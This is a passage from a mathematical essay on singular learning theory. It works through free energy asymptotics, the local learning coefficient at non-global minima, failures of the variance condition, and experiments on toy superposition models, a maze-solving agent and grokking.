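The excess loss w₁²w₂², with a uniform prior on the square from −1 to 1, shows where the log log term comes from. Its volume formula gives v(s) = ¼s^(−1/2) log(1/s), so Z(n) is proportional to n^(−1/2) log n to leading order. At n = 10,000, ½ log n is 4.61 and log log n is 2.22, so the log log term cancels almost half of the ½ log n term. Lau and colleagues write the remainder after λ log n as o_p(log log n) in their main text, which is correct only if the multiplicity is 1, but their appendix includes the missing term.

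### A monomial example with numbers

Let each data point be a pair (x, y) of independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Take B to be the square where w₁ and w₂ run from −1 to 1, which can be used in place of a ball. With z = w₁w₂², let the model on B be the normal distribution with mean (z, √(1 + z²)) and variance 1 in each direction. The mean moves along a hyperbola whose closest point to the true mean is (0, 1), where z = 0. The divergence there is 1/2, so no parameter in B gives the true distribution. Suppose that W also has a separate region containing a parameter with a smaller loss. The origin, w* = (0, 0), is then a local minimum that is not global, and F_n(B) does not depend on the other region.

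The excess loss on the square is exactly

H(w) = ½[z² + (1 + z²) − 1] = z² = w₁²w₂⁴,

which is the earlier loss whose minimisers form a cross, with λ = 1/4 and m = 1. It is already a product of powers, so no resolution is necessary. The log density ratio is

f = z² − xz − y(√(1 + z²) − 1).

Its mean square is at most 2.25z² on the square, so the variance condition holds with c = 2.25. As the fourth step predicts, f is divisible by z = w₁w₂²:

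a = z − x − y(√(1 + z²) − 1)/z.

The last term goes to zero with z. At the minimisers, ξ_n is therefore the sum of the x-values divided by √n, which is a standard normal variable S. Near the minimisers, the exponent in Z_n is approximately −nz² + √n zS.

Under the normalised uniform prior, which has density 1/4, the prior mass with excess loss below s is 2s^(1/4) − s^(1/2). For S = 0, this gives Z_n ≈ ½Γ(1/4) n^(−1/4), or about 1.81 n^(−1/4). When S is nonzero, the noise increases the weight of parameters on one side of w₁ = 0 in Z_n and decreases it on the other. Averaging the two sides replaces exp(−t) in the integral with exp(−t) cosh(S√t).

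The table shows −log Z_n, which equals F_n(B) − nL_n(w*), for three values of S. The values include the s^(1/2) term but omit the noise from y, which typically changes them by at most about 0.01.

| n | λ log n | S = 0 | S = 1 | S = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.30 | 1.76 | 1.63 | 1.20 |
| 100,000,000 | 4.61 | 4.02 | 3.89 | 3.44 |

Multiplying n by 10,000 raises the free energy by about 2.25 whatever the value of S, close to the 2.30 predicted by the formula. Increasing S from 0 to 2, an unusually large fluctuation, lowers the free energy by 0.55 to 0.58 at both sample sizes.

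### The theorem for reinforcement learning

Elliott and colleagues extend the formula to losses that are not log likelihoods. Their general loss has the form

G(w) = ∫ [g(x)q_w(x) − h(x)] dx.

In reinforcement learning, q_w and g are again the probability and regret of a trajectory, and h is zero. The empirical loss G_n is the estimate weighted by probability ratios. Because different policies may collect the trajectories, the data are independent but not identically distributed, so Lyapunov's version of the central limit theorem replaces the usual one.

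The theorem also covers tempered posteriors, which are proportional to exp(−nβG_n(w))φ(w). The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the data influence the posterior. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a smaller β gives more weight to parameters with high loss.

The parameter space must be closed and bounded, the prior positive, and the loss and the prior analytic. In the proof, the parameters of the policies that collect the data also converge to a limit. For reinforcement learning, the theorem adds Assumption 4.1, that no trajectory beats the best expected return from its starting state, and requires the local minimum w₀ to satisfy Assumption 4.2, the counterpart of relatively finite variance. On a small enough neighbourhood U of w₀, the evidence is then

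Z_{n,β}(U) = exp(−nβG_n(w₀)) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) (C + o_p(1)),

where λ and m are the exponent and multiplicity of G − G(w₀), and o_p(1) stands for a random error that goes to zero in probability. For fixed β, taking minus the logarithm gives

F_{n,β}(U) = nβG_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

At a global minimum, C is a fixed number. The contributions of individual trajectories cannot cancel there, so each is divisible by u^(2k), and the noise becomes negligible compared with the signal. At a non-global minimum, Assumption 4.2 guarantees only divisibility by u^k. The noise then remains in the limit, and C is a positive random variable, as it generally is for the log loss.

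The second part of the theorem concerns the average of nG_n under the tempered posterior restricted to U. It equals

nG_n(w₀) + λ/β + o_p(1/β)

if β goes to zero slowly enough that nβ still goes to infinity, as with β = 1/log n. Substituting t = nβu^(2k) shows why a shrinking β helps. The exponent becomes −t + √(βt) ξ_n(u), up to sign, so the noise disappears as β goes to zero. At a global minimum, where the noise is negligible anyway, β may converge to any finite limit.

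The proof for non-global minima is partly new. Elliott and colleagues write out the division by u^k in full, but cite Watanabe's 2009 book for the final integration. Their convergence argument also requires the quotient a to be analytic with finite higher moments, whereas Assumption 4.2 controls only second moments. All the moments are finite, however, if there are finitely many trajectories and each has positive probability under the policies that collect the data.

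The theorem does not directly cover the log loss at a non-global minimum, because it requires q_w to be a probability distribution, and writing the log loss in the general form makes q_w equal to −log p_w. For a realizable truth, Elliott and colleagues rely on Watanabe's original results. Their division argument still applies to the log density ratio without change, because it uses only analyticity and the bound on the mean square.

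### What the borrowed proof requires

Lau and colleagues state the local formula in an appendix and say that it follows from the proof in Watanabe's 2009 book, without writing out a new one. Nagayasu and Watanabe use a similar shortcut for models with several global minimisers that give different distributions. They divide W into regions, factor out the empirical loss at the minimiser in each region, and apply Watanabe's result to what remains.

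The shortcut works because the ball is itself a parameter space of the kind Watanabe's theorem allows, provided the theorem's hypotheses, including the variance bound, hold for the ball. At a non-global minimum, the local formula needs a version of the theorem that does not assume a realizable truth. According to Watanabe's paper on the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, the 2009 book established the asymptotic behaviour of the free energy, and later work extended it to unrealizable truths.

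The free energy formula also requires that no equally good point in the ball has the same coefficient as w* and a larger multiplicity. Lau and colleagues assume that no equally good point in the ball has a smaller coefficient than w*, which does not guarantee this. For the excess loss w₁²w₂², the point (1/2, 0) and the origin both have coefficient 1/2, but their multiplicities are 1 and 2. A ball of radius 0.6 around (1/2, 0) contains the origin and satisfies their assumption, but its free energy includes a term −log log n that is missing from the formula with multiplicity 1. A ball of radius 0.4 excludes the origin and gives the correct formula.

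## How the condition fails, and what the free energy does then

Relatively finite variance fails when there is no constant c for which the mean square of the log density ratio f is at most c times its mean. The free energy then has a different asymptotic form, according to Watanabe's *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024). The form depends on why the condition fails. All the minimisers may give the same distribution, but with too much noise around them, or several different distributions may share the lowest loss.

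### A curve that hugs a circle of constant loss

Watanabe's paper on learning curves contains a one-parameter example with too much noise. The data are points (x, y) in the plane, normally distributed with mean (0, 0) and variance 1 in each direction. The model has the same variance and mean

(a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)).

The loss depends only on the distance from the model's mean to the origin. The squared distance is a² + (a⁴ − a² + 1) = 1 + a⁴, so the divergence is K(a) = (1 + a⁴)/2, which has a single minimum at a = 0.

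At a = 0 the mean is (0, 1), on the unit circle. As a moves away from zero, the mean stays close to the circle, moving outside it by only about a⁴/2. The divergence from the reference, D(a), is about a²/2, while the excess loss is a⁴/2, so the distribution changes much faster than the loss.

With h(a) = √(a⁴ − a² + 1) − 1, which is about −a²/2 near zero, the log density ratio is

f = a⁴/2 − ax − h(a)y.

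Its mean is a⁴/2 and its mean square is about a², so the ratio of the mean square to the mean is about 2/a². This ratio is about 200 at a = 0.1 and grows without bound as a goes to zero.

To find the free energy, let S be the sum of the x-values divided by √n, and T the same for the y-values. They are independent standard normal variables, and

n[L_n(a) − L_n(0)] = na⁴/2 − √n aS − √n h(a)T.

Apart from a constant, the empirical loss is half the squared distance from the model's mean to the sample mean, (S/√n, T/√n). It is constant on circles around the sample mean, which lies slightly off the origin. Because the model's curve follows the unit circle closely, a small sideways shift of that centre moves the nearest point of the curve a long way.

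The first two terms on the right are smallest where 2na³ = √n S, which gives

â = (S/(2√n))^(1/3).

For S = 1 and a million data points, â is about 0.08. In a regular model with one parameter, the typical error would be about 0.001. Substituting 2nâ³ for √n S gives the depth of the dip in the empirical loss:

nâ⁴/2 − 2nâ⁴ = −(3/2)nâ⁴ ≈ −0.595|S|^(4/3) n^(1/3).

The T term adds about 0.31|S|^(2/3) T n^(1/6), which is smaller. At â the second derivative is about 6nâ², of order n^(2/3), so the posterior is approximately a Gaussian with a width of order n^(−1/3). The integral over it contributes (1/3) log n. Together,

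F_n = nL_n(0) − 0.595|S|^(4/3) n^(1/3) + 0.31|S|^(2/3) T n^(1/6) + (1/3) log n + O_p(1).

The volume exponent at a = 0 is 1/4, because a⁴/2 < ε holds on an interval of length proportional to ε^(1/4). The standard formula would therefore give nL_n(0) + (1/4) log n. This expression omits a random term far larger than log n and has the wrong coefficient on log n.

The learning curve changes too. The average of |S|^(4/3) is about 0.83, so the dip lowers the average free energy by about 0.495n^(1/3). The expected loss of the Bayesian prediction is the average increase from F_n to F_{n+1}, which is L(0) − 0.165n^(−2/3). Under the variance condition, the difference from L(0) would be of order 1/n. (The coefficients of n^(−2/3) printed in the paper are all too large by a factor of 2^(4/3), or about 2.5. The paper also effectively gives the depth of the dip as 3nâ⁴ instead of (3/2)nâ⁴.)

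The minus sign means that the Bayesian prediction is better than the prediction from the best single parameter. The Bayesian prediction averages over the posterior, and the average of several points on an arc lies inside the circle, closer to the truth.

One of Watanabe's general results still holds, namely that the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) correctly estimates the expected loss on new data to order n^(−2/3). WAIC is the average training loss of the Bayesian prediction plus the posterior variance of log p(X_i|a), averaged over the data points. With the corrected constants, the first term is L(0) − 0.824n^(−2/3) and the second is about 0.659n^(−2/3). Their sum is L(0) − 0.165n^(−2/3), which matches the expected loss on new data. Watanabe suggests that a more general law may cover models with and without the variance condition.

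### The same failure at a non-global minimum

In Watanabe's example a = 0 is a global minimum. A small change to the model produces the same behaviour at a minimum that is not global. Keep the truth, and let the model's mean be

(1 + θ⁴ − θ⁶)(sin θ, cos θ), for θ between −1.5 and 1.5.

The factor in front is the distance from the origin. It reaches zero at θ ≈ ±1.21, where the model reproduces the truth. The truth is therefore realizable, and the variance condition holds on the whole parameter space with either point as the reference.

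At θ = 0 the distance is 1, and it is at least 1 for every θ between −1 and 1. So θ = 0 is a non-global local minimum, and we can use the interval from −1/2 to 1/2 as the ball. The excess loss there is

H(θ) = (θ⁴ − θ⁶) + (θ⁴ − θ⁶)²/2 ≈ θ⁴.

E[f] is about θ⁴, which is below ε when |θ| is less than about ε^(1/4), so the local learning coefficient is 1/4 with multiplicity 1. But the mean moves by about θ, so E[f²] is about θ² and the ratio E[f²]/E[f] is about 1/θ². This ratio is unbounded near θ = 0, so the variance condition fails on every ball around that point.

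The derivation of the free energy formula fails here at the step where it divides f by the square root of the excess loss. Near the minimum, f is about −θx and the square root is about θ², so the quotient is about −x/θ, which diverges at the minimum and is therefore not analytic there.

Repeating the earlier calculation with nθ⁴ in place of na⁴/2 puts the lowest empirical loss in the ball at

θ̂ ≈ (S/(4√n))^(1/3).

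The loss there, multiplied by n, is lower than at θ = 0 by 3nθ̂⁴, or about 0.47|S|^(4/3) n^(1/3). The second derivative is about 12nθ̂², again of order n^(2/3). Therefore

F_n(B) = nL_n(0) − 0.47|S|^(4/3) n^(1/3) + 0.20|S|^(2/3) T n^(1/6) + (1/3) log n + O_p(1).

We could try to repair the formula by measuring from the lowest empirical loss in the ball, nL_n(θ̂), instead of nL_n(0). This absorbs both random terms that grow with n, but the coefficient of log n is then 1/3, not 1/4.

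If S = 1, T = 0 and the prior is uniform on the ball, then with 10,000 data points F_n(B) − nL_n(0) is about −7.3, whereas without noise it would be 1.7. With 100 million data points, the two values are about −213 and 4.0.

The failure also affects estimates of the coefficient. Lau and colleagues use an estimator based on Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC). It averages the empirical loss over a posterior with inverse temperature β = 1/log n, subtracts the empirical loss at a base point and multiplies the result by nβ. Tempering makes the dip around θ̂ shallower by a factor of log n, but n^(1/3)/log n still goes to infinity, so the tempered posterior also becomes a narrow Gaussian around θ̂. For a Gaussian in one dimension, the average of n[L_n(θ) − L_n(θ̂)] is 1/(2β), so the estimate is 1/2 if the base point is θ̂. If the base point is θ = 0, the estimate is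 lower by 0.47|S|^(4/3) n^(1/3)/log n and goes to minus infinity.

| Quantity | If the condition held | In this model |
|---|---|---|
| Volume exponent at θ = 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Random part of F_n(B) − nL_n(0) | bounded | about −0.47n^(1/3) for S = ±1 |
| Coefficient of log n, measured from the lowest empirical loss in the ball | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Limit of the WBIC-type estimate, measured from the lowest empirical loss | 1/4 | 1/2 |
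| Limit of the WBIC-type estimate, measured from θ = 0 | 1/4 | −∞ |

For S = 1 and T = 0, the two estimates are about 0.6 and −0.5 with 10,000 data points, and about 0.5 and −11 with 100 million. In practice, Lau and colleagues take the base point from training, which corresponds to θ̂. This hides the problem, because the estimate is then close to 1/2, the value for a regular minimum with one parameter.

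Watanabe's 2024 review gives the free energy for an unrealizable truth as the smallest of the local terms nL(w_k) + λ_k log n, one for each region of the parameter space. This formula is valid only if the variance condition holds in each region separately. In the basin around θ = 0, the formula would overestimate the average free energy by about 0.39n^(1/3).

### From n^(1/3) to √n

The scale n^(−1/6) for θ̂ also follows from asking how well the data can distinguish θ from 0. For the normal model,

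E[e^(−ηf)] = exp(−ηH(θ) + η²Δ²/2),

where Δ ≈ θ is the distance between the two means. The central condition from learning theory requires one positive η that keeps this at or below 1 for every θ. Here η can be at most about 2θ², so no single value works all the way down to θ = 0.

The expectation is smallest at η = θ², where it is about exp(−θ⁶/2). Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, use the best exponent of this kind to measure how easily a test can distinguish a distribution from the best one in the model. With n data points, the test becomes reliable when nθ⁶ is large, so parameters with |θ| up to about n^(−1/6) remain plausible.

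Their theorems also do not assume relatively finite variance. They use the prior mass of the neighbourhood where both the mean and the mean square of f are at most ε². Under the variance condition, the bound on the mean square changes only a constant, but in the θ model it shrinks the neighbourhood from |θ| < √ε to about |θ| < ε.

The random term grows faster if the model's curve hugs the circle more closely. Suppose the distance from the origin is about 1 + θ^(2k) near θ = 0, for a whole number k. The signal is then nθ^(2k), and the leading noise term is still −√n θS. They balance where |θ| is of order n^(−1/(4k−2)), which gives the following:

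- The volume exponent is 1/(2k).
- The random term is of order n^((k−1)/(2k−1)).
- The coefficient of log n, measured from the lowest empirical loss, is k/(4k−2).

For k = 1, the minimum is regular, the random term is bounded, and both coefficients are 1/2. For k = 2, the random term is again of order n^(1/3) and the coefficient of log n is 1/3. For k = 3, the random term is of order n^(2/5) and the coefficient of log n is 3/10 instead of 1/6. As k increases, the exponent of n in the random term approaches 1/2.

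The excess loss is never negative, so the noise can lower the free energy by at most √n M_n, where M_n is the largest scaled noise on the ball. If M_n stays bounded in probability, as in the earlier derivation, the reduction is at most of order √n for any model. It can reach that order only if the loss stays exactly constant while the distribution changes.

### Several distributions with the same loss

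In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the data come from N(0, 1), and the model contains the normal distributions with variance 1 whose mean is at most −1 or at least 1. The best means, −1 and 1, are equally good. Kleijn and van der Vaart call the example somewhat artificial and prove that in such cases the posterior concentrates near the finite set of best distributions.

S is again the sum of the data divided by √n. The empirical losses nL_n(1) and nL_n(−1) equal their average minus √n S and plus √n S, respectively. The smaller loss is therefore √n|S| below their average. Since |S| is about 0.80 on average, having two optima lowers the average free energy by about 0.80√n.

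Nagayasu and Watanabe prove the general version for finitely many best distributions, with the variance condition required only in a separate region around each. The average free energy is then

E[F_n] = nL(w₀) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1).

To define μ, let G_i be the limiting normal variable for √n[L(w₀) − L_n(w_i)], where w_i is an optimum in region i. Then μ is the average of the largest G_i. For two optima,

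μ = √(V/(2π)), where V is the variance of log p(X|w₁) − log p(X|w₂).

In the example with means −1 and 1, this difference is 2X, so V = 4 and μ = 0.80, as before.

The number λ̂ is an average of the regions' coefficients, weighted by the probability that each region has the lowest empirical loss. It need not equal any of them. If two regions have coefficients 1/2 and 1 and are equally likely to have the lowest empirical loss, λ̂ is 3/4. The value m̂ is the same kind of average of the multiplicities.

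Nagayasu and Watanabe tested the formula with the single sigmoid unit described earlier, whose two optima are mirror images. They set the standard deviation of the noise to 0.2 and used sample sizes from 100 to 600 in steps of 100. For each sample size, they averaged the free energy over between 10,000 and 60,000 simulated data sets. (The printed prior for the input weight covers only 0 to 20, which would exclude the optimum with the negative weight, so this is presumably a misprint.)

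For this setup, numerical integration gives μ ≈ 1.8. The √n term lowers the average free energy by about 18 at n = 100 and 43 at n = 600, while log n is only 4.6 and 6.4. The simulated averages followed the formula, with a difference that stayed roughly constant as n grew.

If the expected loss on new data has an asymptotic expansion, the same theorem implies that it is L(w₀) − μ/(2√n). Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute the improvement to the posterior being able to concentrate on whichever optimum is nearest to the data. That explains the lower free energy, but not the better predictions, because all the optima have the same loss on new data. In the example with means −1 and 1, the gain comes from samples that the two distributions fit almost equally well. The posterior then mixes them, and the mixture predicts better than either one. Such samples occur with probability of order 1/√n, which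 explains the size of the gain.

Suppose there are finitely many possible outcomes and finitely many best distributions, and the variance condition holds around the parameters of each. Jin shows that, as data accumulate, the posterior almost surely returns to each best distribution infinitely often and never settles on one, whatever their learning coefficients.

The difference in log likelihood between two best distributions is a random walk whose steps have mean zero. After t observations it is typically of order √t, while a difference in local learning coefficients changes the free energy by only a multiple of log t. By the central limit theorem, each distribution has a positive chance at late times of leading all the others in log likelihood by more than this multiple of log t. Kolmogorov's zero–one law then implies that, with probability 1, each does so infinitely often.

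Jin also has to show that each of the best distributions can have a higher likelihood than all the others. If one couldn't, its log density would be a weighted average of the others' log densities. But a weighted geometric mean of different distributions has a total probability below 1, so it can't be a distribution. Jin conjectures that the learning coefficient could select among the best distributions if the posterior used a fractional power of the likelihood.

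### When a smaller ball helps

A small ball around one optimum of the sigmoid unit excludes the other and satisfies the variance condition, so the local free energy is

F_n(B_i) = nL_n(w_i) + log n + O_p(1).

The coefficient is 1 because the minimum is regular and the unit has two parameters. The term −μ√n no longer appears; it came from choosing the smaller of nL_n(w₁) and nL_n(w₂), and does not reflect the shape of either basin. The same remedy works for any finite set of best distributions, if the condition holds around each one.

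It does not work if different distributions with the same loss lie arbitrarily close to w*, as in the earlier model with mean

(1 + r² − r³)(sin θ, cos θ)

and the true mean at the origin. Along its non-global minima, at r = 0, moving θ changes the distribution but not the loss.

Take the reference r = 0, θ = 0 and a ball of radius δ around it. The excess loss is about r², so the volume exponent is 1/2 with multiplicity 1. Along the line r = 0, however, the empirical loss satisfies

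n[L_n(0, θ) − L_n(0, 0)] = −√n[S sin θ + T(cos θ − 1)].

For small δ, the lowest value in the ball is about −δ|S|√n. A smaller ball reduces the coefficient of √n but doesn't change the power of n. With δ = 0.1 and a million data points, the lowest value averages about −80, while (1/2) log n is 6.9.

Even the coefficient of log n is now random. If the direction from the origin to the sample mean falls within the ball's range of θ, the lowest empirical loss is in the interior, with a second derivative of order √n along the circle. Integrating over θ then contributes (1/4) log n and integrating over r contributes (1/2) log n, so the coefficient is 3/4. Otherwise, the lowest empirical loss is at the edge of the ball, where the loss has a slope of order √n. Integrating over θ then contributes (1/2) log n instead, so the coefficient is 1. Both values are larger than the volume exponent, which is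 1/2.

The theorems of Jin and of Nagayasu and Watanabe do not cover this case, because both assume finitely many best distributions.

### A linear network with a one-unit bottleneck

A simple network can also have a continuum of equally good distributions. Consider a linear network that maps the input x to a single hidden unit v·x and then to the output u(v·x), where u and v are vectors of weights. It multiplies the input by the matrix uvᵀ, which has rank at most 1. The true outputs are Mx plus normal noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. The inputs are bounded, and their coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from a constant, the population loss is

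½‖uvᵀ − M‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries.

Let M be a 2×2 matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ > 0. These are the factors by which M stretches two perpendicular input directions. We can choose the axes so that M is diagonal with entries σ₁ and σ₂. The network's best approximation to M keeps σ₁ and replaces σ₂ with zero. Since σ₂ is positive, no choice of weights reproduces M, so the truth is unrealizable.

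Now write any other matrix of rank 1 as c·pqᵀ, where c is positive and the unit vectors p and q make angles α and β with the first axis. Half the squared change in the matrix, which equals the divergence from the reference, is

D = ½(c² + σ₁²) − cσ₁ cos α cos β.

The excess loss is

H = D − cσ₂ sin α sin β.

The subtracted term is the cross term. It represents the part of the second direction that the network begins to transmit as it gives up some of the first. For every c, α and β,

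cσ₁ cos(α − β) ≤ cσ₁ ≤ ½(c² + σ₁²).

Expanding the cosine shows that cσ₁ sin α sin β is at most D. Therefore

H ≥ (1 − σ₂/σ₁)D.

The two sides are equal when c = σ₁ and α = β, that is, when the size of the matrix stays fixed and both vectors turn by the same angle.

If σ₁ > σ₂, Watanabe's renormalizable condition thus holds with A = 1 − σ₂/σ₁. Relatively finite variance holds too, since the outputs are bounded on any bounded set of weights. Near the minimum, the excess loss rises quadratically in c, α and β. The fourth direction, which multiplies u by a number and divides v by the same number, leaves the loss unchanged, so the volume exponent is 3/2.

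If the singular values are equal, the excess loss becomes

H = ½(c − σ₁)² + cσ₁(1 − cos(α − β)).

The loss now depends only on c and the difference between the angles, so the exponent drops to 1. Turning p and q together doesn't change the loss, because the single hidden unit can transmit any one direction and all directions are equally useful. The turned matrices are different functions with the same loss, and every ball around the minimum contains some of them. The variance condition therefore fails, and the local free energy contains a random term of order √n.

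A near-tie between σ₁ and σ₂ also matters at realistic sample sizes. Since E[f²] is at least 2D, the constant c in the variance condition must be at least 2σ₁/(σ₁ − σ₂), which is 200 when σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 0.99. The formula with λ = 3/2 is still correct in the limit, but its bounded remainder is large. Once n is large enough for the quadratic approximation to hold, noise in the direction that turns p and q together lowers the average free energy by at least ½σ₁/(σ₁ − σ₂), which is 50 here. The term (3/2) log n does not reach 50 until n exceeds 10¹⁴.

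The deep linear networks of Lau and colleagues avoided this problem because the truth was realizable. The bottleneck removes that guarantee.

The minima in this example are global, since no rank-1 matrix fits M better. But the calculation uses only the loss near the minimum, so a better solution elsewhere in parameter space would not change the local coefficient or restore the variance condition at a tie.

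## What the coefficient says about a basin that is not the best one

When the variance condition holds on a ball B around w*, the local free energy is nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n, apart from smaller terms. The first term measures how well the network at w* fits the data. The second is roughly minus the log of the fraction of the ball's prior mass on parameters whose loss exceeds that of w* by about 1/n or less. This fraction is roughly n^(−λ), so ten times as much data divides it by 10^λ, which is about 1.8 for λ = 1/4 and about 316 for λ = 5/2.

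The coefficient also affects prediction. If a Bayesian statistician uses only the parameters in B, the average increase from F_n(B) to F_{n+1}(B) is again the expected loss on the next data point. For multiplicity 1 this is about

L(w*) + λ(w*)/n,

provided that the expansion of the average free energy can be differenced term by term. A low coefficient therefore makes the second term small but does nothing about the first. A basin can be simple and still predict badly however much data there is.

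### The posterior leaves the basin

Let w₀ be a global minimum with a ball B₀ around it. Write ΔL = L(w*) − L(w₀), which is positive, and Δλ = λ(w₀) − λ(w*). If we ignore constants and replace L_n by L, the posterior mass of B divided by that of B₀ is

exp(−nΔL) n^Δλ.

The exponential dominates any power of n as n grows, so the posterior mass in the non-global basin goes to zero whatever the two coefficients are, and λ(w*) does not appear in the global free energy formula at any order.

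This conclusion holds even if the variance condition fails. In that case, noise can lower the local free energy by an amount of order √n, but nΔL grows faster.

### Where two basins balance

At finite n, the simpler basin can hold more mass if Δλ is positive. The two balance when

nΔL = Δλ log n.

With ΔL = 0.01 and Δλ = 5, this becomes n/log n = 500, which gives n ≈ 4,170. (A second solution, just above n = 1, has no statistical meaning.)

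| n | nΔL | Δλ log n | Basin with more mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | non-global, by a factor of 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 4,000 | 40.0 | 41.5 | non-global, by a factor of 4 |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | neither |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | global, by a factor of 1,700 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | global, by a factor of 3 × 10²³ |

The switch is abrupt because each basin's posterior weight depends exponentially on its free energy. By the formula for prediction within a basin, the global basin predicts new data better once ΔL exceeds Δλ/n, which happens at n = 500. However, the posterior gives more weight to the other basin until n = 4,170, because the free energy adds up the prediction losses on all the data so far, including the global basin's larger early losses.

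The calculation leaves out the constants in the two free energies, which depend on the prior and on how steeply the loss rises. Near the balance point, the logarithm of the mass ratio changes by about 0.0088 per data point, so adding 1 to the global basin's constant delays the switch by about 114 data points. Suppose Δλ = 5 comes from ten extra curved directions and the loss curves ten times as strongly along each of them. The global basin's volume is then smaller by a factor of 10⁵, which adds 11.5 to its constant and moves the balance point to about 5,450 data points. A difference of 1 in the multiplicities would shift it by about 240.

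Replacing L_n by L also drops a random term that grows like √n. If w₀ reproduces the true distribution, the log density ratio between the two minima has a variance of about 2ΔL = 0.02 per data point. Over 4,170 data points, its sum has a standard deviation of about 9, which is enough to shift the sample size at which the two minima balance by roughly 1,000 in either direction.

These corrections matter unless they are small compared with Δλ log n, which is 42 here and would be only 69 at a million data points with the same Δλ.

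With more than two basins, the one with the lowest value of L + λ(log n)/n holds the most mass, again ignoring constants. If we plot L against λ for each basin, the basins that hold the most mass at some n lie on the lower edge of the convex hull. As n grows, the posterior moves along this edge towards lower loss and higher λ. A basin above the edge never holds the most mass, even if it comes to hold more than some of the others.

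### Pentagons and hexagons

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on a network small enough for exact calculation. The network is an autoencoder, trained to reproduce its input, with six inputs and two hidden units. It computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W has six two-dimensional columns and b has six biases, for a total of 18 parameters. Only one input is active at a time, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

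At several critical points of the loss, the nonzero columns of W form a regular polygon. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a coefficient of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a coefficient of 8.5. The pentagon does not use the sixth input, so the two entries in the sixth column of W and the sixth bias can vary without changing the loss. The hexagon fixes these three parameters, which raises the coefficient by 3/2.

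Without constant terms, the balance equation predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at n ≈ 445. Chen and colleagues added the difference in log prior density between the two points, 2.75, and obtained n ≈ 601. They sampled the posterior with a Markov chain method, using a standard normal prior and ten data sets for each n, and sorted the samples by the number of corners in the convex hull of the columns and the number of positive biases. Hexagons became more common than pentagons in the samples between n = 600 and n = 700.

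The agreement is tentative, because the constant omits the curvature of the two basins and the size of their flat sets. The paper also gives the likelihood as proportional to exp(−½‖x − f‖²), which would make the loss half the squared error, but the calculation uses the full squared error. Including the factor of ½ moves the predicted switch to about 1,320. The prediction therefore matches only if the sampler used the likelihood without the ½, or if the omitted terms make up the difference.

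The pentagon is a local minimum of the population loss but not a global one. Chen and colleagues write the excess loss near it as a sum of squares with positive coefficients, and the hexagon has a lower loss. They assume the variance condition for every region they compare, but we can check it at the pentagon. Rotating all the columns together, or slightly changing the sixth column and its bias, leaves the output unchanged for every input. These changes account for four directions, and the loss curves upwards in the other 14. By the earlier test for flat directions, the condition therefore holds on a small ball. Watanabe's general proof does not apply directly, because ReLU prevents the log density ratio from being analytic, but Chen and colleagues note that simpler methods suffice for minima of this kind.

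### A mouse looking for cheese

Elliott and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in reinforcement learning, where regret replaces the loss. The agent is a mouse that moves through an 11 × 11 grid to reach a piece of cheese. In most of the analysis, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random position in the rest. They used a standard policy gradient method to train a convolutional network that chose the mouse's moves.

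Training typically passed through three phases:

- **Phase 1:** the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
- **Phase 2:** it heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese is on the way.
- **Phase 3:** it takes a shortest path to the cheese.

Over 25 training runs, the mean estimated coefficients in phases 1, 2 and 3 were 28, 126 and 329, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. The estimate rose sharply at each transition while regret fell. Late in phase 3 the estimate drifted down although the policy hardly changed, so it depends on how the network represents a policy as well as on what the policy does.

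Elliott and colleagues connect these results to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. A mouse whose training stopped in phase 2 would head for the corner instead of the cheese. Under their free energy formula, such a policy can hold more posterior mass than the optimal one if it is simple enough for the amount of data.

The evidence for non-global minima is weaker for phases 1 and 2 than for the pentagon. Elliott and colleagues treat both phases as local minima of the regret but do not prove it. Training eventually leaves both phases, so the plateaus could also be saddle points or gentle slopes, where the coefficient is undefined. Non-global minima also need a separate check of the variance condition, which the experiments do not include. Nor do the experiments test the balance equation, because a regression on the training settings,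 not the coefficients and regrets, predicts when phase 1 ends.

### Grokking and the training loss

In grokking, a network improves on new data long after it has fitted its training data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) explains this as a move from a memorising basin to a generalising one. Both basins have almost zero training loss, so ΔL is close to zero and which basin has more posterior mass depends on their coefficients. In this account the generalising basin has the lower coefficient, so λ falls during grokking, whereas it rose in the other two experiments.

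The network adds two numbers modulo a prime p, using K hidden units that square their inputs. Each unit has 3p weights, one of which is redundant because rescaling the incoming weights can compensate for rescaling the outgoing ones. For a generic solution Cullen and colleagues derive

λ = ½ min(K(3p − 1), p²(2p + 1)).

The second number is the dimension of the space of possible outputs of this type, so extra units stop adding to the coefficient once they can fill that space. A solution that effectively uses fewer distinct units has a lower coefficient. In experiments, estimates of the coefficient from the training data tracked the onset of generalisation.

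These basins do not count as non-global minima of the population loss in the sense used here, because Cullen and colleagues compare basins of the empirical loss on a fixed training set. If we treat the training set as the whole population, two basins with exactly zero loss are both global minima and both reproduce the correct outputs, so the variance condition holds automatically. Under the true population loss, the memorising network does badly on unseen pairs and may not be at a local minimum of that loss. The paper adopts Watanabe's standard assumptions without checking them for that case.

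### Complexity and generalisation

Some results about the coefficient do not involve a posterior. The inequality of Muta and Imaizumi, that the rank of the Hessian is at most 2λ(w*), holds at every local minimum of an analytic loss, global or not. The proof is short:

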